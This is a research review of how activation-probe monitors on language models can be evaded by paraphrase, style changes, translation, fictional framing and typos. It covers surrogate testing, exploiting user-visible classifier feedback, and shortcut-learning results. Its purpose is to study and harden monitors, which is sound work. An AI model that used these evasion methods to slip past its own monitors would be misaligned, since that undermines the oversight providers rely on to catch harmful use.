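# Paraphrase and LLM-Written Rewriting Attacks on Activation-Based Monitors

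## Activation monitors and attackers who can only change the text

An activation monitor is a small classifier that flags harmful use of a large language model by reading the model's internal state instead of its text. It combines some of the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a message into one score. If the score is high enough, the company running the model can refuse the request, send it to a stricter check or put the account under review.

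Companies want activation monitors mainly for the worst cases, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The first defence is to train the model to refuse, but this sometimes fails. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) start from the view that current refusal training is not robust enough, and they add monitoring on top of it in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a case study from Google DeepMind.

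People trying to get past a monitor usually can't see or change the model's activations, but they can change the text. They can paraphrase a request, translate it, or have a character in a story make it, and they can use a second language model to produce thousands of such rewrites. Whether this works depends on whether the monitor responds to a message's harmful purpose or to the words that usually accompany such a purpose.

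### From text to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, the model computes a vector (a list of numbers, typically thousands of them) for every token. This vector is the token's activation at that layer. It depends on the preceding text as well as the token itself, so the word "shoot" has different activations after a paragraph about photography and after one about rifles. Because activations reflect context, people hope to learn more from them than from a list of suspicious words.

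A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations. To build one, a developer runs messages labeled harmful or harmless through the model, saves the activations from a chosen layer (Kramár and colleagues use one halfway through the model), and fits a set of weights that best separates the two groups. This doesn't change the language model itself. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 as a diagnostic tool for finding out what information a network holds at each layer. Developers later used probes to flag harmful messages, and a probe that does this on a deployed model is called an activation monitor.

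The simplest design is the mean-pooled linear probe:

score = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ + b

Here n is the number of tokens in the message, and xⱼ is the activation of token j. The vector w and the constant b are learned in training. w has one weight for each number in the activation, and w·xⱼ is the total after each number is multiplied by its weight. The sum in the formula runs over all n tokens. Combining many tokens into one score is called pooling. Other designs use the maximum or a learned weighting instead of the mean, and some use only a single token.

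The monitor then converts the score to a value between 0 and 1 with the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and flags the message if σ(score) is above a threshold, τ. Suppose a message has four tokens, whose products with w are 0.2, −0.1, 3.1 and 0.4. Their mean is 0.9. If b is −0.5, the score is 0.4 and σ(0.4) is about 0.6, so the monitor flags the message if τ is 0.5 but not if it is 0.9.

The weights w in the formula define one direction in a space of thousands of dimensions, and the score measures how far the average activation lies along it. Changes perpendicular to it don't affect the score. To get below the threshold of 0.5 in the example, an attacker's rewrite has to lower the score by 0.4, which it can do by changing what the message means or only how it sounds.

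### Why developers use probes

The usual alternative to a probe is a text guard, a language model that reads the conversation and labels it safe or unsafe. Text guards can work well, but they are expensive. Kramár and colleagues point out that a guard about as capable as the model it protects could double the cost of running the service. A probe avoids nearly all of that cost because the language model has already computed the activations to write its reply.

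Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, calculate that a probe reading 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each needs one multiplication and one addition per number, or about 377,000 operations per token. They calculate that a small text guard with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, report that probes use six orders of magnitude less computation than medium-sized language models that did the same job about as well. The ratio depends on which systems are compared, but in both papers the probe needs very little computation, which matters for a monitor that has to check every message.

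Probes are therefore now used outside research. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google now runs in the public versions of Gemini. Cunningham and colleagues describe a cascade for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a linear probe checks every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute.

A second attraction of probes is that they may catch reworded requests that a text guard misinterprets. A probe reads the guarded model's activations, and if that model has interpreted a disguised request well enough to help, its activations should reflect the request's purpose. However, the probe reads only the direction that its training examples picked out, and the purpose of an oddly phrased request may not show up along that direction.

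### Why false alarms set the limits

A monitor's false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags, and its miss rate is the share of harmful inputs it does not flag. Many papers give recall instead of the miss rate; recall is one minus the miss rate. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but raises the miss rate, so either rate means little without the other.

Researchers who want a single figure that doesn't depend on the threshold commonly use AUROC, the chance that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. But a monitor can have a high AUROC and still be unusable. If 2% of harmless messages score above every harmful message and the other 98% score below every harmful message, the AUROC is 0.98. Yet a threshold that flags 1% of harmless messages would be above every harmful message's score, so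 the monitor would catch no harmful messages. The more useful papers therefore report recall at 1% false positives, the share of harmful inputs caught at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless ones.

Even a 1% false-positive rate is high, because harmful messages are so rare. If 100 out of a million messages are harmful, that rate produces about 10,000 false alarms and at most 100 true ones, so at least 99% of alarms are false. Reviewing the false alarms at one minute each would take a person about 167 hours. Cutting the rate to 0.1% still leaves about 1,000 false alarms, or ten for every harmful message.

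Both companies set thresholds to keep false alarms on ordinary traffic rare. Kramár and colleagues count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss, but they count one on a harmless security question that resembles an attack less than half as heavily as a miss. Cunningham and colleagues set most of their thresholds so that a classifier refuses 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. When they ran their finished system silently on live traffic in December 2025, it flagged 0.05%. An earlier Anthropic system had refused 0.38% of traffic, and they cite that rate as one of the things that limited its use.

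Companies sometimes choose to accept more false positives, though. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately set that model's cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests it knew were probably harmless, as a "safety margin". According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company went further in biology and blocked almost all queries at launch, and a later update cut the number of biology requests diverted to a less capable model by about 85%. Blocking so many requests was practical partly because users still got an answer from the less capable model.

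A monitor's false-positive rate depends on its threshold and the kind of traffic it is used on. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) shows that a threshold can transfer poorly to new prompts. On a set of prompts independent of the one used for tuning, its probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. An attacker wants the opposite error, in which a harmful prompt sounds harmless and is missed, but a probe that relies on how prompts sound can make both.

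### What the attacker can see

Security researchers classify attackers by what they know and what they can access. A white-box attacker can see the monitor's weights and gradients. A gradient shows how the score would change with each small change to the input, so the attacker can calculate which edits will lower it. A black-box attacker can't see the weights or gradients but can query the monitor repeatedly, submitting a message and seeing the score or verdict each time. A no-box attacker knows how the method works, perhaps from a published paper, but can't query the deployed monitor.

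Sources label attackers differently. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. SC Media's summary of an earlier edition of the NIST guide describes black-box attackers as having little or no knowledge of the model. The stricter distinction between querying the monitor and only knowing its design follows *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026).

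A no-box attacker who knows the monitor's method can still build or download a stand-in, called a surrogate, test rewrites against it in private, and send only the ones that evade it. If the real monitor is a fixed, publicly available program, the surrogate is an exact copy, so any rewrite that evades one also evades the other. Aremu and colleagues set out to solve this problem with a secret key. A surrogate for an activation probe is harder to build because the attacker needs activations to train it on, and getting those requires access to the weights of the same model or a similar enough one.

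Aremu and colleagues call an attack adaptive if the attacker built it using output from the monitor or from another monitor of the same family. Retrying after the language model refuses doesn't count, because a refusal gives the attacker information only about the model. The distinction is easy to miss in practice because a user may not know whether the model or the monitor rejected the request.

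### What feedback a real user gets

Aremu and colleagues assume that the provider reviews flagged conversations afterwards and the user learns nothing when the monitor fires, so repeated attempts teach an attacker nothing about the monitor. Most commercial services work differently. Their public pages use the terms "classifiers" or "safeguards" without specifying which of them are probes, but they do describe what happens to the user when one fires.

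Users are often told that their request was flagged. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that some flagged requests go to a weaker model, with a visible notice, and that others are blocked outright. Developers who use the API learn more, because for Fable 5 Anthropic returns a field naming the category of classifier responsible, which distinguishes a classifier's block from the model's own refusal. From each such response, an attacker learns whether one wording was flagged, which is a small amount of black-box access.

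Seeking this feedback can lead to charges, warnings and bans. Anthropic bills for some refused requests, and says it does so to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It also warns users whose prompts seem to break its rules, and may ban them for repeated violations. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, but that figure covers every kind of violation, so it is weak evidence about monitors in particular. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Safety checks*, an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach high risk levels gets an error and a warning email, and loses access to the model if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. Another OpenAI page lists attempts to bypass safeguards among the reasons for an account warning. An attacker who works by trial and error on the live service therefore has a limited number of tries per account,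 which is a good reason to experiment on a surrogate instead.

In June 2026 Anthropic apologised for safeguards on Fable 5 that had left users to infer why an answer had changed, and made those safeguards visible, as WinBuzzer (2026) reported. Providers face a dilemma because honest users want to know when a classifier has altered their answer, but the same notice helps anyone probing the classifier for gaps.

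OpenAI's help page for users who run into these checks, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, warns, "Changing the wording does not change whether a request is allowed". That is surely right as a statement of the rules, but whether a classifier's decisions also stay the same when the wording changes has to be measured.

### The kinds of rewrite

A rewrite is a changed version of a request that keeps its intent. A harmless question, such as "How do I get red wine out of a wool carpet?", can illustrate the main kinds. A paraphrase asks the same thing in other words, such as "What will lift a claret stain from a woollen rug?" A change of style keeps the content but turns the question into, for example, a legal notice, a text message full of slang or a rhyming couplet. Translation puts it into another language. Fictional framing moves it into a story, such as one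 about a butler who must remove the stain before guests arrive, and asks for a detailed account of what he does.

These kinds of rewriting can be combined, and they differ in how much they change the text. A paraphrase may swap a handful of tokens, while a fictional frame can add hundreds around the request. A mean-pooled probe includes all the added tokens in its average.

Prefilling is a closely related attack that also needs only text, though it isn't strictly a rewrite. The attacker leaves the request unchanged and, where the service allows it, supplies the opening words of the model's reply so that the model continues from them.

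Aremu and colleagues distinguish templates, which are fixed wrappers that the attacker puts around any request, from attacks that rewrite the request repeatedly and keep what works. Reusing a template takes no extra work, but because its text is fixed, a developer can collect the popular ones and train on them. When a language model writes a new version for every request, there is no such fixed pattern to collect.

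Ciphers and scattered fragments change the text more than ordinary rewording does. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers had beaten an older generation of text classifiers by spreading pieces of a request through harmless material, or by having the model answer in disguised terms. The model has to do extra work to recover the request or encode the answer, which lowers its performance. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% under one attack of this type and 49% under another. Ordinary rewording requires much less extra work, so there is less reason to expect the model's answers to suffer.

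### What counts as success

An attack succeeds only if the model gives harmful help and the monitor doesn't flag it. Aremu and colleagues define success this way, as do Kramár and colleagues. A rewrite that gets past the monitor still fails if the model refuses. One that gets a full answer also fails if the monitor flags it, at least where the flag blocks the answer or leads someone to review it.

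A rewrite that loses the harmful intent doesn't count as a successful attack either, and counting it as one is the easiest way to get a misleading experimental result. Language models asked to reword a harmful request may tone it down. If a request for help with a burglary is reworded as a question about how locks work, the monitor should let it pass, but an experiment that doesn't check whether the intent survived would record a miss.

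A rewrite that has become harmless produces a harmless reply, so Kramár and colleagues exclude such rewrites by judging the reply. They give the original request to a version of Gemini without safety training, and an automated judge compares its answer with the reply to the rewritten request. The attack counts only if the reply is at least as harmful as that answer. Cunningham and colleagues set a lower bar in their tests with human attackers, where a reply counts as harmful if it meets at least half as many points on a checklist as an unprotected model's answer. Anthropic applies a related idea in its draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools already offer is rated "Informational", even if the method is clever.

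Percentages from different papers can also measure different things. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 rewrites, the model gives harmful help on 50 of them, and the monitor misses 40 of those 50. Aremu and colleagues would report an evasion rate of 80%, which describes the monitor alone, because they count only the cases in which the model gave harmful help. The attacker's success rate per attempt is 4%, which reflects both the monitor and the model's own refusals. A test that runs a probe over a file of reworded requests, without asking the model to answer them, gives neither number. Its miss rate on text is still useful, but it doesn't show how many of those requests would have got help from the model.

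## Do probes read meaning or wording? Controlled tests

A probe learns whatever best separates its harmful training examples from its harmless ones, which may not be harm. If most of the harmful examples are questions and most of the harmless ones are commands, a probe can get nearly everything right by telling questions from commands. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call this shortcut learning. A shortcut is a rule that works on standard tests but fails when conditions change. Their examples include an image classifier that recognised cows on grass but not on a beach, because it relied on the grass, and a pneumonia detector that worked much worse on X-rays from new hospitals than on those from familiar ones. The detector had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the image, and to predict pneumonia from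 how common it was there.

Standard tests miss shortcuts because developers usually shuffle all the examples and set some aside for testing, so the test examples contain the same shortcuts as the training examples. Geirhos and colleagues point out that no such test can distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule. Distinguishing them requires examples on which the two rules disagree, such as a cow on a beach for an image classifier, or a harmful request phrased like a harmless one for a probe. An attacker who rewords requests is looking for such examples.

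### Near-perfect scores that do not carry over

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes for harmful prompts rely on shortcuts. They trained support vector machine classifiers to separate one set of harmful prompts from one set of harmless prompts, using the last token's activation at the last layer of seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same two sets was consistently above 98%.

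The probes did far worse on prompts from other sets. Wang and colleagues trained them on harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. These probes caught between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% of those in AdvBench. Larger models didn't help. When trained with BeaverTailsEval, the probe caught 29% of HarmBench on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 13% on the 70-billion-parameter version.

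A badly placed threshold can't be the whole explanation. In nine of the fourteen combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless prompts in Dolly, another unseen set, than of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. One probe on Gemma-3-27B flagged about 10% of Dolly and none of HarmBench. Lowering its threshold might catch some harmful prompts but would also cause more false alarms on Dolly.

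The training sets may explain this. Alpaca consists mostly of instructions, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy", while ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions. A probe trained on them could learn to tell questions from instructions, and it would then let through prompts from HarmBench and AdvBench, which are mostly instructions.

The failure did not depend much on how Wang and colleagues built the probe. They got similar results with other classifiers, other layers and models without safety training. Even probes on first-layer activations were 94% to 98% accurate on familiar prompts. The model has done little to interpret the text by that layer, so classifying familiar prompts evidently requires little interpretation.

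A classifier can do well on the usual test without a language model. Wang and colleagues ran the same test on a naive Bayes classifier, which counts words and short runs of words and estimates how typical each is of harmful prompts. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, got AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 from word counts alone on data for detecting toxicity and jailbreaks. The usual test is therefore too easy to show whether a probe reads meaning or counts words. These results don't prove that the probes were counting words, since two classifiers can give the same right answers for different reasons.

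### Changing the content, then the phrasing

To test what the probes relied on, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that responds to harm should classify nearly all of these prompts as harmless, but the probes did so for only 8% to 37% of them, depending on the model and datasets.

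Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o reword the harmless prompts, keeping the meaning but changing the sentence structure. On the prompts derived from AdvBench, the share that the probe classified as harmless rose from 20.6% to 96.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 24.4% to 82.7% for Gemma-3-4B, and from 26.4% to 99.8% for Qwen2.5-14B.

This is strong evidence that phrasing can change a probe's verdict. It's tempting to conclude that harmful requests would get through just as easily after rewording, but that doesn't follow, because every prompt in the rewording experiment was harmless. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B and AdvBench:

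| | AdvBench's phrasing | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | nearly all flagged | not measured |
| Harmless content | 79.4% flagged | 4.0% flagged |

The missing result doesn't follow from the other three. Suppose a probe's score starts at −2, AdvBench's phrasing adds 3, and the probe flags anything above 0. The probe then flags harmless content in AdvBench's phrasing, which scores 1, but not after rewording, when it scores −2. If harmful content adds 1, a reworded harmful request scores −1 and the probe misses it. If harmful content adds 3, the same request scores 1 and the probe flags it. Both probes would produce the three results in the table, but only the first is easy to evade by rewording.

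Wang and colleagues come closest to measuring the missing case in their HarmBench test, where harmful content in unfamiliar phrasing mostly went undetected. But HarmBench may also cover different subjects from the training sets, so phrasing may not be the only cause.

Single words also affect a probe's score. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which includes innocent questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. An attacker would hope that removing alarming words from a harmful request lowers its score, but this test doesn't show how often that would work because it also used only harmless prompts.

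The language models did much better when Wang and colleagues asked them whether a prompt was malicious. Three models correctly labelled 96.5% to 99.8% of the prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench, and almost all of those in Alpaca and Dolly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise harm but the probes fail to use this ability. That is plausible, but asking the question changes what the model computes, so a model may work out whether a request is harmful when asked, but not when it is about to answer the request. Developers have tried adding such a question to the input as a defence.

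### The same activations with better training data

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, measured all four combinations in a similar design, but for probes meant to detect whether a prompt comes from a test of the model or from ordinary use. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions, which have a fixed layout, and chat messages, which don't, so a probe can tell them apart by layout alone.

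Devbunova had a language model rewrite chat messages as benchmark questions. A probe trained on the usual data labelled 94.5% of them as tests, and it labelled none of a set of conversational test prompts as tests. She then trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and layout. It mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten chat messages and labelled every conversational test prompt correctly. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the groups, but the usual training data did not require the probe to use it.

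The improved probe may still depend on shortcuts. Devbunova trained and tested it on prompts from the same four sources, so it could have learned to recognise each source. Her experiments also used only one model, Llama-3.1-8B.

When Devbunova gave the chat messages a formal, academic tone but kept their layout, the original probe still labelled almost none of them as tests. Rewriting the messages as benchmark questions, by contrast, changed the probe's label for nearly all of them. For an attacker, the amount of rewording therefore matters less than whether it changes the features that the particular probe relies on.

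### Training on many datasets

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on only two datasets, which makes it easy for the probe to learn shortcuts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions an attacker plants in material the model will read, such as an email).

Fomin ran leave-one-dataset-out tests, training a probe on all the datasets but one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for every dataset. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when he shuffled the datasets together and 0.912 in the leave-one-out tests. Across four models from three families, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

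When AdvBench was left out of training, Fomin's probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench prompts, while the best probe that Wang and colleagues trained on the same model caught 41.7%. Fomin's more varied training data probably explains much of this difference. But that data still included HarmBench, whose prompts produce activations similar to AdvBench's. When Fomin left out both datasets, the probe caught 44.6% of their prompts, down from 71.1%.

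The probe did worse on HarmBench, catching 42.8% of its prompts when only that dataset was left out of training. Some of the misses may have nothing to do with wording, because HarmBench includes kinds of harmful requests that the other datasets may not cover. Devbunova lists 100 of HarmBench's 400 prompts as copyright-related, and a probe trained on requests about crime and violence could easily miss a request for song lyrics. But even if Fomin's probe missed all 100, it caught only about 57% of the other 300.

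These figures also depend on the readout position, the token whose activation the probe reads. Fomin mainly used the last token of the user's message. When he instead used the last token before the model's reply, the probe caught 65% of HarmBench, but its recall on a dataset of malicious emails fell from 71% to 29%.

### Did shortcuts cause the drop?

Six of Fomin's datasets contained only harmful prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe could classify those prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from its activation with 89% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing.

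To look for individual shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. He trained a probe on these features and counted a feature as a shortcut if it lost at least half its weight when he left out some dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts by this definition.

Removing those 14 features barely changed the average AUROC on datasets with both harmful and harmless prompts (from 0.867 to 0.866), because other features compensated. Fomin therefore says he does "not claim shortcuts cause the gap".

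That caution is right, but the experiment doesn't rule out shortcuts either. The autoencoder has 131,072 features, and if many of them indicate where a prompt came from, a probe that loses 14 can use others. The experiment shows that those 14 weren't necessary, but not how much of the drop comes from shortcuts in general and how much from unfamiliar kinds of harm.

Another of Fomin's experiments suggests that a developer can't simply delete the shortcuts. When he removed the 16 activation directions that best identified the dataset, average accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The directions that identify datasets apparently also carry information about harm. The effect varied widely between datasets, with accuracy rising by 21 points on the malicious emails and falling by 34 points on a dataset of attacks planted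 in the output of software tools.

Fomin also compared his probe with text guards, and the probe did better on disguised requests. With thresholds set for a 3% false-positive rate, Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks, while the probe caught 63.9% of the plain requests and 55.6% of the jailbreaks. The jailbreaks weren't rewrites of the same plain requests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disguise, but it is some evidence that a probe can catch requests that get past a text guard because they are disguised. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, closer to what companies accept on ordinary traffic, the probe caught only 45.8% of the plain requests and 20.4% of the jailbreaks.

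### When the words do not give the label away

A fairer comparison of probes and word counts needs harmful and harmless prompts that share their vocabulary. XSTest pairs its innocent questions with harmful ones that use the same alarming words, so "kill" appears in a question about a person as well as in one about a program. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (October 2026), Marios Tsatsos divided XSTest into eight groups of related prompts and tested on each group in turn after training on the other seven.

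On four base models (models that have not yet had chat training), the probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier, which counted short runs of characters. The probes outperformed this classifier on every group for every model, so activations contain useful information that these counts lack.

This helps to interpret the false alarm rates of 40% to 80% that Wang and colleagues found on XSTest's harmless prompts. Unlike Tsatsos's probes, theirs had not been trained on prompts of this kind. The studies differ in other ways too, but the most likely explanation is that a probe learns to distinguish harmless uses of "kill" from harmful ones when its training examples require it.

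However, a classifier that only adds up weights for words or characters is an easy baseline to beat, because it can't easily learn that "kill" is harmless when its object is a computer program. A small language model that reads the text probably could, but Tsatsos didn't test one. His result shows that probes make some use of context, but not that they respond to a request's purpose.

The probes' lead over the text-only classifier also shrank when Tsatsos tested the same probes on OR-Bench, which contains harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. The probes' AUROCs were 0.669 to 0.840, against 0.640 for the classifier. On Llama-3.1-8B the lead was only 0.03. When he used ordinary Alpaca instructions as the harmless examples instead, every probe scored between 0.944 and 0.998, so testing only against Alpaca would have made the probes look nearly perfect.

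Thresholds transferred even less well. At a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's. The change of authors was enough to get most of the harmful OR-Bench prompts past the probes, even though nobody had reworded them to evade detection.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026) compared a probe with a classifier based on word counts on eleven datasets about safety and compliance with rules, leaving out one dataset at a time. Both had an average AUROC of 0.728. The probe did better on five datasets and the word-count classifier on six, often by a lot. On compliance cases with the stated outcome removed, the probe scored 0.783 and the word-count classifier 0.523, but on legal questions the probe scored 0.549 and the word-count classifier 0.865. A better-trained probe might have won overall, since this one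 took its weights from the difference between average activations, using only about ten labelled pairs from each dataset.

They also built a test in which counting words can't help. Each item has two rules and two situations, which combine into four cases. For example, one rule might require a company to delete records within 90 days and the other to keep them for at least 90 days. The company keeps its records for 30 days in one situation and 400 in the other. Each rule and each situation appears in one case where the rule is broken and one where it is obeyed, so neither alone reveals the answer. Word counts scored exactly 0.5, as the design guarantees, and the existing probes scored 0.50 to 0.54. The best probe that Sadhu and colleagues trained on these cases reached 0.670. Text guards did no better than the existing probes, but a language model that reasoned step by step scored 0.849 on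 a sample of the cases.

The harm in a request can also depend on how its parts combine, although asking for help with a weapon differs from obeying a records policy. An attacker could write a request in which no single part looks harmful, and a probe that responds to a general impression of wrongdoing may miss it.

*The Illusion of Intent*, an ICML paper, tests probes for malicious intent by removing the most predictive words instead of balancing them. It reports that the probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. A score that far below chance means the probes mostly ranked harmful prompts below harmless ones, so the edit must have left or created a misleading cue as well as removing useful ones. The result is good evidence that the probes depend on words, but a poor guide to how they would score on a careful paraphrase.

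*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports smaller losses for probes that detect sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). Removing the text that revealed the behaviour reduced AUROC by 8 to 38 points.

### From unfamiliar prompts to deliberate rewrites

Results on unfamiliar datasets may make rewording look more effective than it is, because a new dataset can change the subject, author, layout and definition of harm at once. Paraphrasing a request for a weapon doesn't change its subject, which a probe trained on varied data may detect however the attacker phrases the request.

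The same results could also make probes look safer than they are, because nobody chose those prompts to evade the probe. An attacker can use a surrogate to try many wordings with little effort. If each wording has an independent 10% chance of getting past the probe, at least one of 20 will get past it about 88% of the time. Fomin similarly cautions that a probe trained with his method may do well on left-out datasets and still be vulnerable to attacks designed to evade it.

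These experiments also tested only the classifiers, so their miss rates aren't attack success rates.

A direct test would take harmful requests that a probe catches, reword them, check that the intent is unchanged, and run the probe on them again, using a threshold set on ordinary traffic. Researchers have already run similar style tests on deception probes.

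## How far small edits move a model's activations

A typing error is about the smallest possible rewrite. Unlike switching to another dataset, it doesn't change a request's subject, author or purpose, so if a probe's classification changes, the edit must be the cause. Whether the classification changes depends on how far the edit moves the activation that the probe uses, and in which direction.

### When a shift changes the verdict

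Take a linear probe that reads a single activation, h, and gives it the score w·h + b. If a rewrite changes the activation to h + Δ, the new score is

w·(h + Δ) + b = (w·h + b) + w·Δ

so the score changes by w·Δ. Call the amount by which the original score exceeded the threshold the margin, m. The probe misses the rewritten request if the rewrite lowers the score by m or more, that is, if w·Δ ≤ −m.

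The size of w·Δ depends on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle φ between them:

w·Δ = ‖w‖ ‖Δ‖ cos φ

The shortest shift that works points directly against w and has length m/‖w‖. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) derives this standard result for linear classifiers. A shift in any other direction has to be longer, because only the part along w changes the probe's score. The textbook also shows why such a shift needn't change the correct answer. If w points in a different direction from the one that truly separates the two classes, an input can cross the classifier's boundary without crossing the true one. This is the case for a probe that has learned a shortcut.

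Researchers often report shifts as angles. If a rewrite rotates an activation by θ and keeps its length R the same, the old and new activations form two equal sides of a triangle and Δ is the third side, so

‖Δ‖ = 2R sin(θ/2)

Rotating an activation vector of length R = 10 moves it by about 1.7 at 10° and 7.7 at 45°. Cosine similarity, a more common measure, is 0.98 for the first rotation and 0.71 for the second, which makes them look closer in size than they are.

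Suppose w has length 1 and a request has a margin of 2. A rotation of 10° can't bring the score below the probe's threshold, because even a shift directly against w would lower it by only 1.7. A rotation of 45° produces a shift of length 7.7, which is enough if at least 26% of that length points against w. A random shift would almost never meet this condition. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the part of a random vector that lies along any given direction is typically about 1/64 of its length, so a random shift of 7.7 would change the score by about 0.12. The angle therefore gives only an upper limit on how far a rewrite can lower the score.

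In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) used a probe that distinguishes ordinary prompts from tests. Random rewording barely changed the share of prompts above the probe's threshold (from 14.8% to 15.1%), while rewrites selected for their probe scores raised it to 26.4%. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that further training of a base model rotated the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts by up to 35°, yet the base model's probe still ranked prompts about as well as before.

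A white-box attacker on an image classifier can choose Δ almost freely. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) showed that shifting every pixel slightly in the direction set by w adds up to a large change in the score. Someone who edits text has much less control, because they can change Δ only through the words they give the language model.

### What a typo does to the activations

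In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) measured how far ordinary typing errors shift a model's activations. They took 100 harmless prompts of 100 to 300 words, replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, and compared the activations before and after at four depths in each of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

At the misspelled token, the activation rotated by 43° to 56° on average, with no consistent trend across layers. Its length hardly changed, so the triangle formula applies and gives shifts of 7.3 to 9.4 for R = 10.

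A large rotation at that position isn't surprising, since the model is reading a different token there. But the rotation faded quickly, falling below 15% of its size at the typo within about ten tokens. This may be partly because models correct typos internally. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) identified neurons and attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that are active when the input contains typos and seem to repair them from context. David and colleagues didn't test whether this repair causes the fading.

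Because of the fading, errors near the readout position affect a single-token probe most. The angles below come from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, at the last token of the user's message. The final column applies the triangle formula to them.

| Change to the prompt | Distance from the readout | Rotation at the readout | Length of the shift if R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing space | 10 tokens | 3.4° | 0.6 |
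| Typo in a word | 10 tokens | 4.7° | 0.8 |
| Full stop for a final question mark | 1 token | 7.9° | 1.4 |
| Unusual symbol for a final question mark | 1 token | 26.4° | 4.6 |
| An unrelated prompt | n/a | 34.6° | 5.9 |

One odd symbol at the end of a message rotated the activation about three-quarters as far as replacing the entire message did (see the last row). A second typo increased the effect on later tokens to roughly 1.6 to 2 times that of the first typo alone.

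### Why recall can fall while AUROC barely moves

To test how these shifts affect a monitor, David and colleagues trained a linear probe on the same token and layer. Their 168,440 examples came from 29 datasets and included jailbreaks, prompt injections, harmful requests and scams, as well as ordinary prompts. They then added a few errors to each test message, mostly near the end. These were misspellings, a misplaced capital and changed punctuation, and they averaged 3.3 characters per message.

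At a 1% false positive rate, the probe's recall fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so its miss rate rose more than fivefold. Its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925.

Both results are possible because most harmful messages' scores hardly moved. The median change was about zero, but 5% of the messages lost 0.49 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the messages that fell below the threshold still outscored nearly all harmless ones. With typing errors, the probe caught 85.4% of harmful messages at 1% false positives and 96.7% at 5%. The difference, 11.3% of harmful messages, scored between those two thresholds, so a monitor using the stricter one misses them all. Each of these messages still outscored at least 95% of harmless ones. AUROC measures how often a harmful message outscores a harmless one, so these messages lower it by at most 0.113 × 0.05, or about 0.006.

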